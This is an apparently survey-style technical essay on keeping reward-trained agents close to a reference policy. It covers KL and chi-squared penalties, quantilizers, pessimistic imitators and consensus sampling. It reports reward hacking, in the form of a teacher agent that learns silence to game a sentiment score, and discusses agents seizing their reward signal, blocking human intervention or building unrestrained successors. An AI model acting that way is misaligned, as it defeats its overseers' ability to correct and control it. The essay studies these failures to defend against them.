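In the insulin task, penalising differences from the reference policy's actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on that policy. Penalising differences in occupancy achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did. KL and chi-squared penalties on occupancy gave similar results, so nearly all of that benefit came from comparing occupancy rather than from the choice of divergence. In the pandemic task, even the chi-squared penalty on occupancy closed only about a tenth of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward.

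These figures are for the best weight for each kind of penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward, so the results at other weights matter too. In traffic, the best weight for the chi-squared penalty on occupancy was a fifth of the ceiling. At the ceiling, the true return was −1,850, still better than the reference policy's −2,280. At a twentieth of the ceiling, the true return fell to about −54,000. As with the KL penalty, setting the weight too high did much less damage than setting it too low.

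The choice between actions and occupancy does not matter for a chatbot that receives a prompt and writes one reply. The prompt does not depend on the model, so two models that write similar replies also have similar occupancy measures. The choice of divergence made a small difference when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot against a small reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. The median true reward was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 with no penalty.

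The bigger difference was in reliability. A language-model judge compared the trained chatbots' answers with the reference model's. All five chatbots trained with the chi-squared penalty won between 52% and 54% of comparisons, but one of the five trained with the KL penalty won only 12%. Five runs are too few to estimate how often such a failure happens. For agents that use tools or hold long conversations, the environment responds to what the model does, so measuring distance between actions is again different from measuring distance between occupancies.

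### Limits that ignore the size of the reward

An engineer can limit the distance instead of penalising it. One natural measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.1 means that no event's probability may differ between the two policies by more than 10 percentage points.

This limit does little to prevent rare disasters. In the four-action example, the agent that maximises the proxy under this limit stops picking C and moves almost all of C's probability to D. It then picks D 10% of the time, about a thousand times as often as the demonstrator, and its true return is −3.5. With a limit of 0.01, it would still pick D about 1% of the time. Total variation treats moving one percentage point from C to B the same as moving one from C to D, so the agent shifts as much probability as the limit allows to the action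 with the highest proxy reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove in general that, under a total-variation limit, an action can become more likely than under the reference policy only if it is optimal for the proxy. This holds even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy demonstrator. A KL limit at least rules out actions the reference policy never takes.

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, instead limit the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible behaviours by proxy reward, keeps the top share $q$, and samples from that share in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities. With $q = 0.1$, it behaves as the demonstrator does in the tenth of cases with the highest proxy reward.

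Keeping only a share $q$ makes each remaining behaviour at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[c].$$

The bound holds however bad the proxy is, and it covers kinds of damage that nobody thought to measure. If the demonstrator causes \$5 of damage per task on average, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes at most \$50 per task on average.

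A quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions by reward, so the size of a reward does not affect it. In the four-action example, raising D's proxy reward from 10 to 1,000 would not change how often it picks D. With a fixed KL weight, the same change would make the agent pick D almost every time.

| Method | Probability of B | Probability of D | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, weight 2.5 | 50% | 0.27% | 1.81 |
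| Chi-squared penalty, weight 0.54 | 99.8% | 0.23% | 2.88 |
| Total-variation limit of 0.1 | 30% | 10% | −3.5 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.95 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.001$ | 90% | 10% | −2.3 |

The best-of-$n$ sampling that Gao and colleagues used has a similar guarantee. The chance that a harmful answer appears among $n$ samples is at most $n$ times the chance that it appears in a single sample, so choosing the best of ten can make a harmful answer at most ten times as likely.

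The bound is useful only if the demonstrator's expected harm is small enough to remain acceptable after it is multiplied. If D is a road death, a rate of one in 1,000 decisions is unacceptable, and the original one in 10,000 was already bad. The engineer also needs to apply the limit to whole episodes, because if an agent with $q = 0.5$ makes a fresh choice at each of 20 steps, a harmful sequence can become up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely.

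The four-action example also makes quantilizers and the chi-squared penalty look better than they are, because the demonstrator already picks B 30% of the time. If B were as rare as D, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could pick it at most once in 1,000 decisions on average.

### Chi-squared penalties and scarce preference data

A proxy can also be wrong because it comes from too few comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a chi-squared penalty to deal with this problem. They start from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of replies that people have compared. DPO inverts the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, so that the model's own probabilities imply a reward for each reply $a$:

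$$r(a) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} + \text{constant}.$$

Training adjusts the model until these implied rewards predict people's choices. Huang and colleagues change one line, replacing the logarithm with

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} + \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

The new term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a reply's probability to exactly zero, as it does for A and C in the four-action example, and the inversion then fails.

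If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under the combined penalty can make a reply at most $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as the reference does, up to a constant factor. Under KL alone, the limit is about $e^{R/\beta}$. When $R$ is ten times $\beta$, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

The smaller ratio leads to a better guarantee about data. For a target policy $\pi^*$, let

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\rho(a)}\right],$$

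which is one plus the chi-squared divergence defined above. With a suitable $\beta$, the number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the target's return grows in proportion to $C/\varepsilon^2$. In the four-action example, $C$ is 3.3 for always picking B and 10,000 for always picking D. Guaranteeing a return close to that of B therefore takes about 3,000 times fewer comparisons than doing the same for D.

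Guarantees for DPO instead depend on whichever candidate policy the data cover worst, even if they cover the target well. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a cloning loss to DPO does not fix this in general. Earlier work proved that it does, but only by assuming that mixtures of the candidate policies are also candidates, which is unrealistic for language models.

The new method's guarantee, too, holds only if people's choices follow a standard statistical model based on the true reward, and the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities the engineer does not know. The method also addresses only errors due to limited data. If people consistently prefer a harmful reply because they cannot see the harm, more comparisons will teach the model to produce it.

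### Hard limits from a separate safe demonstrator

A penalty for departing from a cautious demonstrator also preserves habits that have nothing to do with safety, such as driving slowly. An engineer who has two kinds of demonstrations can separate these. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, use some that are safe but possibly slow, and others that perform well but may be unsafe. Their agent matches the fast demonstrator's occupancy measure as closely as it can, while staying within the states and actions that the safe demonstrator sometimes visits:

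$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{fast}}) \quad\text{such that } \mu_\pi(s,a) = 0 \text{ wherever } \mu_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=0.$$

It now matters only whether the safe demonstrator ever does something, not how often. If the safe demonstrator takes a shortcut once in a hundred trips, the agent may take it every time.

A finite set of recordings cannot show directly what the safe demonstrator would never do. Seo and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from a larger unlabelled collection, and set its threshold to reject fewer than 1% of the safe examples. They prove that a policy confined to the accepted region has a high probability of never visiting an unsafe region. The proof relies on assumptions about the classifier's accuracy and on the assumption that everything the safe demonstrator does is safe.

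This guarantee does not cover the policy they actually train, which can leave the accepted region because it gives every action some probability. Moving each proposed action back into the region reduces the problem, but in some states the agent may find no acceptable action.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on 38 simulated driving and robot tasks, with ten safe and ten fast demonstrations for each, plus the unlabelled collection. A method counted as safe on a task if its average safety cost was within a set limit, so it could still commit some violations. For comparison, DemoDICE-S matches the fast demonstrator with a KL penalty for departing from the safe one.

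| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Tasks with the best return among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 31 of 38 | 19 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 of 38 | 9 |
| Cloning the fast demonstrator | 5 of 38 | 1 |

The hard limit performed better than the KL penalty, as the theory suggests, because the agent no longer had to copy how often the safe demonstrator took each action. It did not make the agent safe on more tasks than the KL penalty did. A version of the KL method that also learned from the unlabelled data stayed within the cost limit on only 12 tasks.

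They then trained a real wheeled robot to drive around two obstacles, using 114 runs that one person drove with a joystick. In ten trials, the DexDICE robot reached the goal every time, in 17 seconds on average, without coming too close to an obstacle. A robot that cloned only the cautious runs took 36 seconds and succeeded eight times. DexDICE's ten successes are encouraging but statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

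The method needs the safe and fast demonstrators' behaviour to overlap, because if every fast route passes through places the safe demonstrator avoids, the limit leaves the agent with only slow routes. Performance also suffered with only two safe demonstrations, which were too few to show where it was safe to go.

### Inferring unstated safety rules

Sometimes the safety rules aren't written down, but recordings of unsafe behaviour are available, such as cars running red lights. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses a small set of unsafe recordings and a large set of successful recordings whose safety varies. It trains a cost model to give the unsafe recordings a higher total cost than those in the larger set. It then trains a policy to clone the behaviour in the larger set while minimising the predicted long-term cost.

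This resembles TD3+BC, with a prediction of harm in place of the prediction of reward. On six simulated tasks, the policies kept high returns at lower safety costs than the other imitation methods, and Burnwal and colleagues report outperforming the best of them by nearly 2.8 times. In one navigation task, performance gradually declined as they cut the number of unsafe examples from 50 to 5. A cost model cannot easily learn to avoid a kind of danger missing from its examples.

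*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method in which the agent receives the task reward and 40 safe human demonstrations, but no information about safety costs. A classifier estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones. The agent learns from the task reward in familiar states. In unfamiliar states, it receives a penalty, and a further training term discourages it from valuing any action above the action in a matched demonstration.

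| Task | Human: reward, cost | SAC (reward only): reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4, 0 | 27.5, 49 | 5.3, 34 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3, 0 | 58.8, 392 | 27.1, 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1, 0 | 19.5, 299 | −3.8, 70 |
| Push an object | 7.5, 0 | 1.5, 245 | −0.6, 57 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by between 30% and about 92% compared with SAC, but earned much less reward. In three of the four tasks, the human demonstrators earned more reward than SafeQIL and had no safety cost. A GAIL-style imitator trained on the same demonstrations had higher safety costs than SafeQIL on every task, between 34 and 98.

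## When the reference policy is only a model of the demonstrator

A penalty or limit keeps an agent close to its reference policy, which is usually an imitator of the demonstrator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that, because the imitator differs from the demonstrator, an agent can stay close to even an excellent imitator and still do things the demonstrator would never do.

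Their simplest example amounts to a coin. Suppose the demonstrator's coin always lands tails, the imitator's lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \approx 0.005, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) = 0,$$

but $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$ is infinite.

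The same thing can happen in the four-action example. Suppose the demonstrator never picks D and picks C 10% of the time, while the imitator gives D a probability of 0.0001. This error lowers the imitator's average log-probability on held-out demonstrations by only 0.0001 nats, which is far too little to notice. With the demonstrator as the reference and a KL weight of 1, the best policy never picks D and has a true return of 2.54. With the imitator as the reference and the same weight, the best policy picks D 22% of the time and has a true return of about −9.

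Better training does not remove all such leftover probabilities, because no finite set of demonstrations can show that the demonstrator never picks D.

### High reward for a small KL cost

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could be producing the demonstrator's actions. A program $n$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts those actions. The imitator's prediction, written $\xi$, is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

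An event $E$ is any property of the agent's history that a program can check, such as "the next action will probably send an email to the White House". Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that checks for it, and let $U$ be the utility the agent maximises, such as the sum of its rewards. Suppose $E$ happens for the first time after a history $h$. Then for any target $v$ below the best achievable value, some policy $\pi$ has an expected utility above $v$ and satisfies

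$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;\le\; \bigl[K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d\,\bigr]\ln 2.$$

The paper states a slightly looser bound, but its proof gives this one. The divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, and $d$ is a small constant. The bound does not depend on how safe the demonstrator is.

The proof gives every program a twin:

1. Take any program that might describe the demonstrator. Its twin behaves identically until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows it.
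2. The twin needs extra code for the event, the utility, the search and the point at which to stop searching. This adds at most $\Delta$ bits, where $\Delta$ is the sum in the square brackets, so the twin's starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
3. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When $E$ happens, the twins therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it, which limits the KL divergence to $\Delta\ln 2$.

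With $\Delta = 20$, the twins have about a millionth of the weight. A pure imitator would follow them about once in a million cases, so the theorem is compatible with the view that pure imitation is safe. An agent trained on reward can follow them every time, using about 14 nats of its KL budget. Imitating faithfully until a suitable event occurs uses none of the budget, so the agent can also save all of it for afterwards.

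The least familiar term, $K(v\,\xi(h))$, is the length of the shortest program that computes the target value multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far. This program can be short even when the probability is tiny. Writing down $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ takes roughly 40 bits, and a few more bits are enough to set $v$ within 10% of the best value. If all the terms add up to 100 bits, the bound is about 69 nats in total, or 0.007 nats per action over 10,000 actions.

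The theorem concerns high utility, which is harmful only if the utility function is flawed. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can permanently secure near-maximal reward only by unsafe means, such as taking control of its reward signal and preventing people from intervening. If the reward were accurate, the same result would be desirable, because the agent could become nearly optimal while staying close to the reference policy.

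The theorem also relies on KL divergence penalising rare behaviour only lightly. The same proof limits the chi-squared divergence only to $2^\Delta - 1$, about a million when $\Delta = 20$, so a chi-squared penalty could penalise the twins' behaviour heavily. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could raise that behaviour's probability only from one in a million to one in 100,000. But these stricter measures also restrict useful behaviour to which the imitator assigns an equally low probability.

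### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet appeared in the data. Once an event has appeared, the data can contradict a twin that switches at that event, so the agent has to wait for something new. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of the last month of your life with the simplest one of your second month. The recent one is more complicated, but perhaps not by much.

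They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "the step number is now $T$". However long the agent has run, some later step number has a very short description.

Powers of two show the effect. The next power of two is at most twice the current step number, and describing it mostly means describing its exponent. The exponent is 20 at about a million steps and 30 at about a billion. Both numbers fit in five bits, so a thousandfold increase in experience hardly changes the complexity of the next such event.

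A real network is unlikely to reserve probability for a change of behaviour at step $2^{30}$. New circumstances that take few words to describe would be more relevant. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the score as reward. The reference policy was also Mixtral, without any training on reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

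A fixed KL weight did not work. Once the agent found a strategy with high reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to stop this prevented the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore gave the agent a KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the network's proposed probabilities with Mixtral's so that the KL divergence matched that amount. The budget grew from zero to its final value over the first half of training.

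With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or make the student's silence certain, but it still used most of that budget to move towards silence.

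GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy with the smaller budget, treating the untrained reference as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Reference against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

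These results come from three training runs at each budget, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned too little.

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one real conversation in 22,000, so they infer that the agent was probably further from the human-written text than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but nobody measured the distance to the text, and Mixtral's training data may include broken transcripts or blank worksheets.

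The experiment supports some parts of the theory:

- The reference gave meaningful probability to behaviour that people would probably not show, and the agent exploited this.
- The behaviour was simple, and continuing it cost little once it had begun. This fits the claim that imitators are reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.
- The experiment did not test whether near-optimal policies tend to be simple *because* they are near-optimal. Silence would be just as simple under a reward that discouraged it.
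- The agent did not wait for an unprecedented event before changing its behaviour, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian average over programs.

Cohen and colleagues accept that both Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full failure that the theorem describes.

### Total budgets and per-token budgets

Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After several empty lines, Mixtral assigns a high probability to another one, so the agent can continue the pattern with almost no additional divergence. This resembles the proof, where switching to the twins' policy adds divergence once and following it adds no more.

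Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode to 512 tokens and trained the agents further with the same total budgets. This halved the average KL divergence per token, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats with the 20-nat budget. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although a lower divergence per token might be expected to make an agent look more like the reference.

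A per-token limit therefore becomes weaker as episodes get longer. At 0.05 nats per token, an agent can diverge from the reference policy by about 13 nats over 256 tokens and 500 nats over 10,000. A fixed penalty weight has the same problem, even when it applies to the total divergence. Suppose a switch in behaviour adds 20 nats, the weight is 0.1, and the new behaviour earns an extra 0.1 units of reward per reply. The penalty for switching is 2 units, which the extra reward matches after 20 replies and exceeds in longer episodes.

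Engineers who train long-running agents should therefore limit the total divergence from the reference model over the whole task and record the steps at which it occurs. An early burst of divergence followed by almost none, which a low average would hide, is a sign that the agent has switched to a pattern the reference model will continue.

### Objections to the theory

Cohen and colleagues' imitator considers every possible program, which no neural network does. They reply that it is an ideal of careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about increasingly careful systems. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. If the approximation is rough, we can learn little about a real network from the theorem's numbers of bits. But the mechanism requires only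 an imitator that assigns some probability to bad behaviour and an agent that searches for that behaviour, and the teacher experiment had both.

A commenter on a post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues about the paper raises a different objection: if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too, so an imitation penalty need not be more limited than the reward. Someone replied that rewards can extend further, because people can reasonably reward an agent for curing malaria even if they would never take some of the steps themselves. I find the reply convincing for tasks whose outcome is easy to judge, but it also implies that a penalty strict enough to prevent strange harmful behaviour will block strange useful behaviour.

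Another comment compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. It suggests applying the KL penalty at several scales, to a summary of the conversation as well as to each token. A summary such as "the teacher never spoke" would look odd to a person, but the comment acknowledges that it is unclear whether a language model would also give it a low probability.

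### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead. They use an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all models at least as probable, including itself. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the set gives:

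$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} \nu(a).$$

These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models are plausible, with weights of 99% and 1%.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Weighted average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.50 |
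| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.10 |

The penalty for always picking D is 6.9 nats relative to the weighted average, but infinite relative to the pessimistic imitator. The pessimistic imitator uses the minimum probability across the models, so an action gets zero probability if any model gives it zero, even when other models keep its average above zero.

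Each request also provides evidence about which model is correct. If Model 1 is correct and $\alpha$ is 0.0001, Model 2 drops out of the set after about 42 requests. With a 10% chance of asking at each step, that takes about 420 steps, after which the imitator copies Model 1 exactly.

The guarantee follows directly from taking the minimum. If the demonstrator's true policy $\mu$ is in the plausible set, then $\nu_\alpha(a) \le \mu(a)$ for every action, and so

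$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

An agent that stays within a KL budget relative to the pessimistic imitator therefore stays within the same budget relative to the demonstrator. If the budget is finite, the agent can never take an action that the demonstrator would never take. The true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in a million, an $\alpha$ of $10^{-8}$ makes that probability at least 99%.

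Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also show that requests for help become rare. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Every step with a 10% chance of asking adds 0.001 to the sum, so the agent cannot keep asking that often forever. The bound is very loose. In a toy simulation, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda used about half a million candidate models to imitate a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. With equal starting weights, the bound on the sum would be about $10^{50}$, but the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, which included more than 10,000 recommendations. No client left the agency in any of the 20 runs.

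The proofs hold only if the true policy is among the candidates, but no computer model of a person is exactly right. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires an estimate of the true policy's starting weight. Collecting many demonstrations at the start would usually help by raising that weight.

Nobody has an efficient way to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model. In unfamiliar situations, the plausible models may differ so much that every action gets zero probability from at least one of them, and the agent must then ask for help or refuse to act. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow performance somewhat beyond human level, but not the best that a superhuman system could achieve.

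### Pessimism about the outcome

An agent can also be pessimistic about the world instead of about its mentor. The reward-seeking agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* collects the most probable world models until they cover a share $p$ of its belief, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case return across those models. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a mentor acts instead if even the best plan has a worst-case value of zero. The mentor may also take over when a randomly sampled estimate of the mentor's return is sufficiently higher than the agent's worst case.

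Here, twins make the agent safer. For any event $E$, there is a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The data cannot rule out this model before $E$ happens. If it is in the set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or hands over to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ before the mentor does is at least

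$$1 - \frac{1-p}{c_E\,w},$$

where $w$ is the starting weight of the true world model and $c_E$ is the twin's weight relative to it.

The designers do not need to know what $E$ is or how to recognise it, but the required pessimism can be extreme. If $c_E$ is one in a million and $w$ is 0.5, guaranteeing 99% safety requires $p$ to be about 99.9999995%.

The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and its requests to the mentor fade to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to prefer the action with reward 1. A KL penalty of any fixed size would limit this harmless improvement.

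*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall to $-L$. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from a novel plan. If it assigns probability $x$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its predicted value is at most $1-(L+1)x$. A mentor takes over when the predicted value falls to −1 or below. If $L = 1{,}000$, a 0.2% probability of receiving $-L$ forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

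They prove that, if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ for a fixed constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the $L$ required. It also doubles the bound on how often the agent has to hand over for safety, which is

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The agent also hands control to its mentors at random so that it can learn from them, and the share of time it spends doing this shrinks towards zero. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the theorem would still leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 26% after a billion. A practical version would need to reduce this share faster, and the proof would not cover that schedule.

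Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is not computable, and that it avoids good novelty as well as bad. If success would be a simple event that no mentor has ever caused, the agent cannot cause it. The agent might also build a successor that lacks the same restraint, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

### Methods closer to practice

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that decides when to ask for help by measuring how far its current situation is from those it has seen, instead of using Bayesian averages over programs. When the distance is large, the agent asks, and the mentor shows what they would do. The method assumes that what the agent knows about one situation applies approximately to similar ones. Under this and other standard assumptions, the agent's average performance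 approaches the mentor's and its rate of requests falls to zero, even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same situation twice.

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations take more numbers to describe. With $n$ numbers, the bound on the average shortfall over $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. The method also depends on a distance measure that is large when the difference between two situations is dangerous. A measure that compares camera images pixel by pixel could fail this requirement, because a traffic light turning red changes very few pixels.

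For a language model, the nearest practical equivalent of the pessimistic imitator would be to train several imitators separately and use the lowest probability any of them gives each action as the reference. Suppose five imitators give D probabilities ranging from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The penalty for always picking D is then 13.8 nats relative to the minimum, compared with 9.2 nats relative to the imitator that gives D the highest probability. Cohen and colleagues consider this approach a possible step forward, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe could occur, unless there is a strong argument that the imitators cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on similar data may have the same leftover probabilities.

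Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, have tested a related method. It combines $k$ models, of which at least $s$ should be safe, although nobody needs to know which ones:

1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$.
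4. If the method rejects the output, try again, and give no answer after $R$ failed attempts.

The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the safest $s$ models. This holds however "unsafe" is defined, even if the definition includes harms nobody could detect by inspecting the output.

In a small test, Kalai and colleagues combined two ordinary sources of images with one that hid a credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would produce a hidden number a third of the time. Their method produced none in 30 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. With one attempt per prompt, it gave no answer 37% of the time, and with four it always answered. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources used the same image model and the harmful source gave each of its own images a probability of 1.

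The method is much harder to apply to separately trained language models. Two harmless models may write equally good answers in different words, so the method rejects nearly everything, and the problem can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends it by tracking acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and excluding models that appear unsafe for a particular task.

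Consensus sampling filters the outputs of models that are already trained. Training an agent on reward with such a combination of models as its reference policy would test Cohen and colleagues' proposal more directly, because the agent would search for any bad behaviour that all the models still allow.
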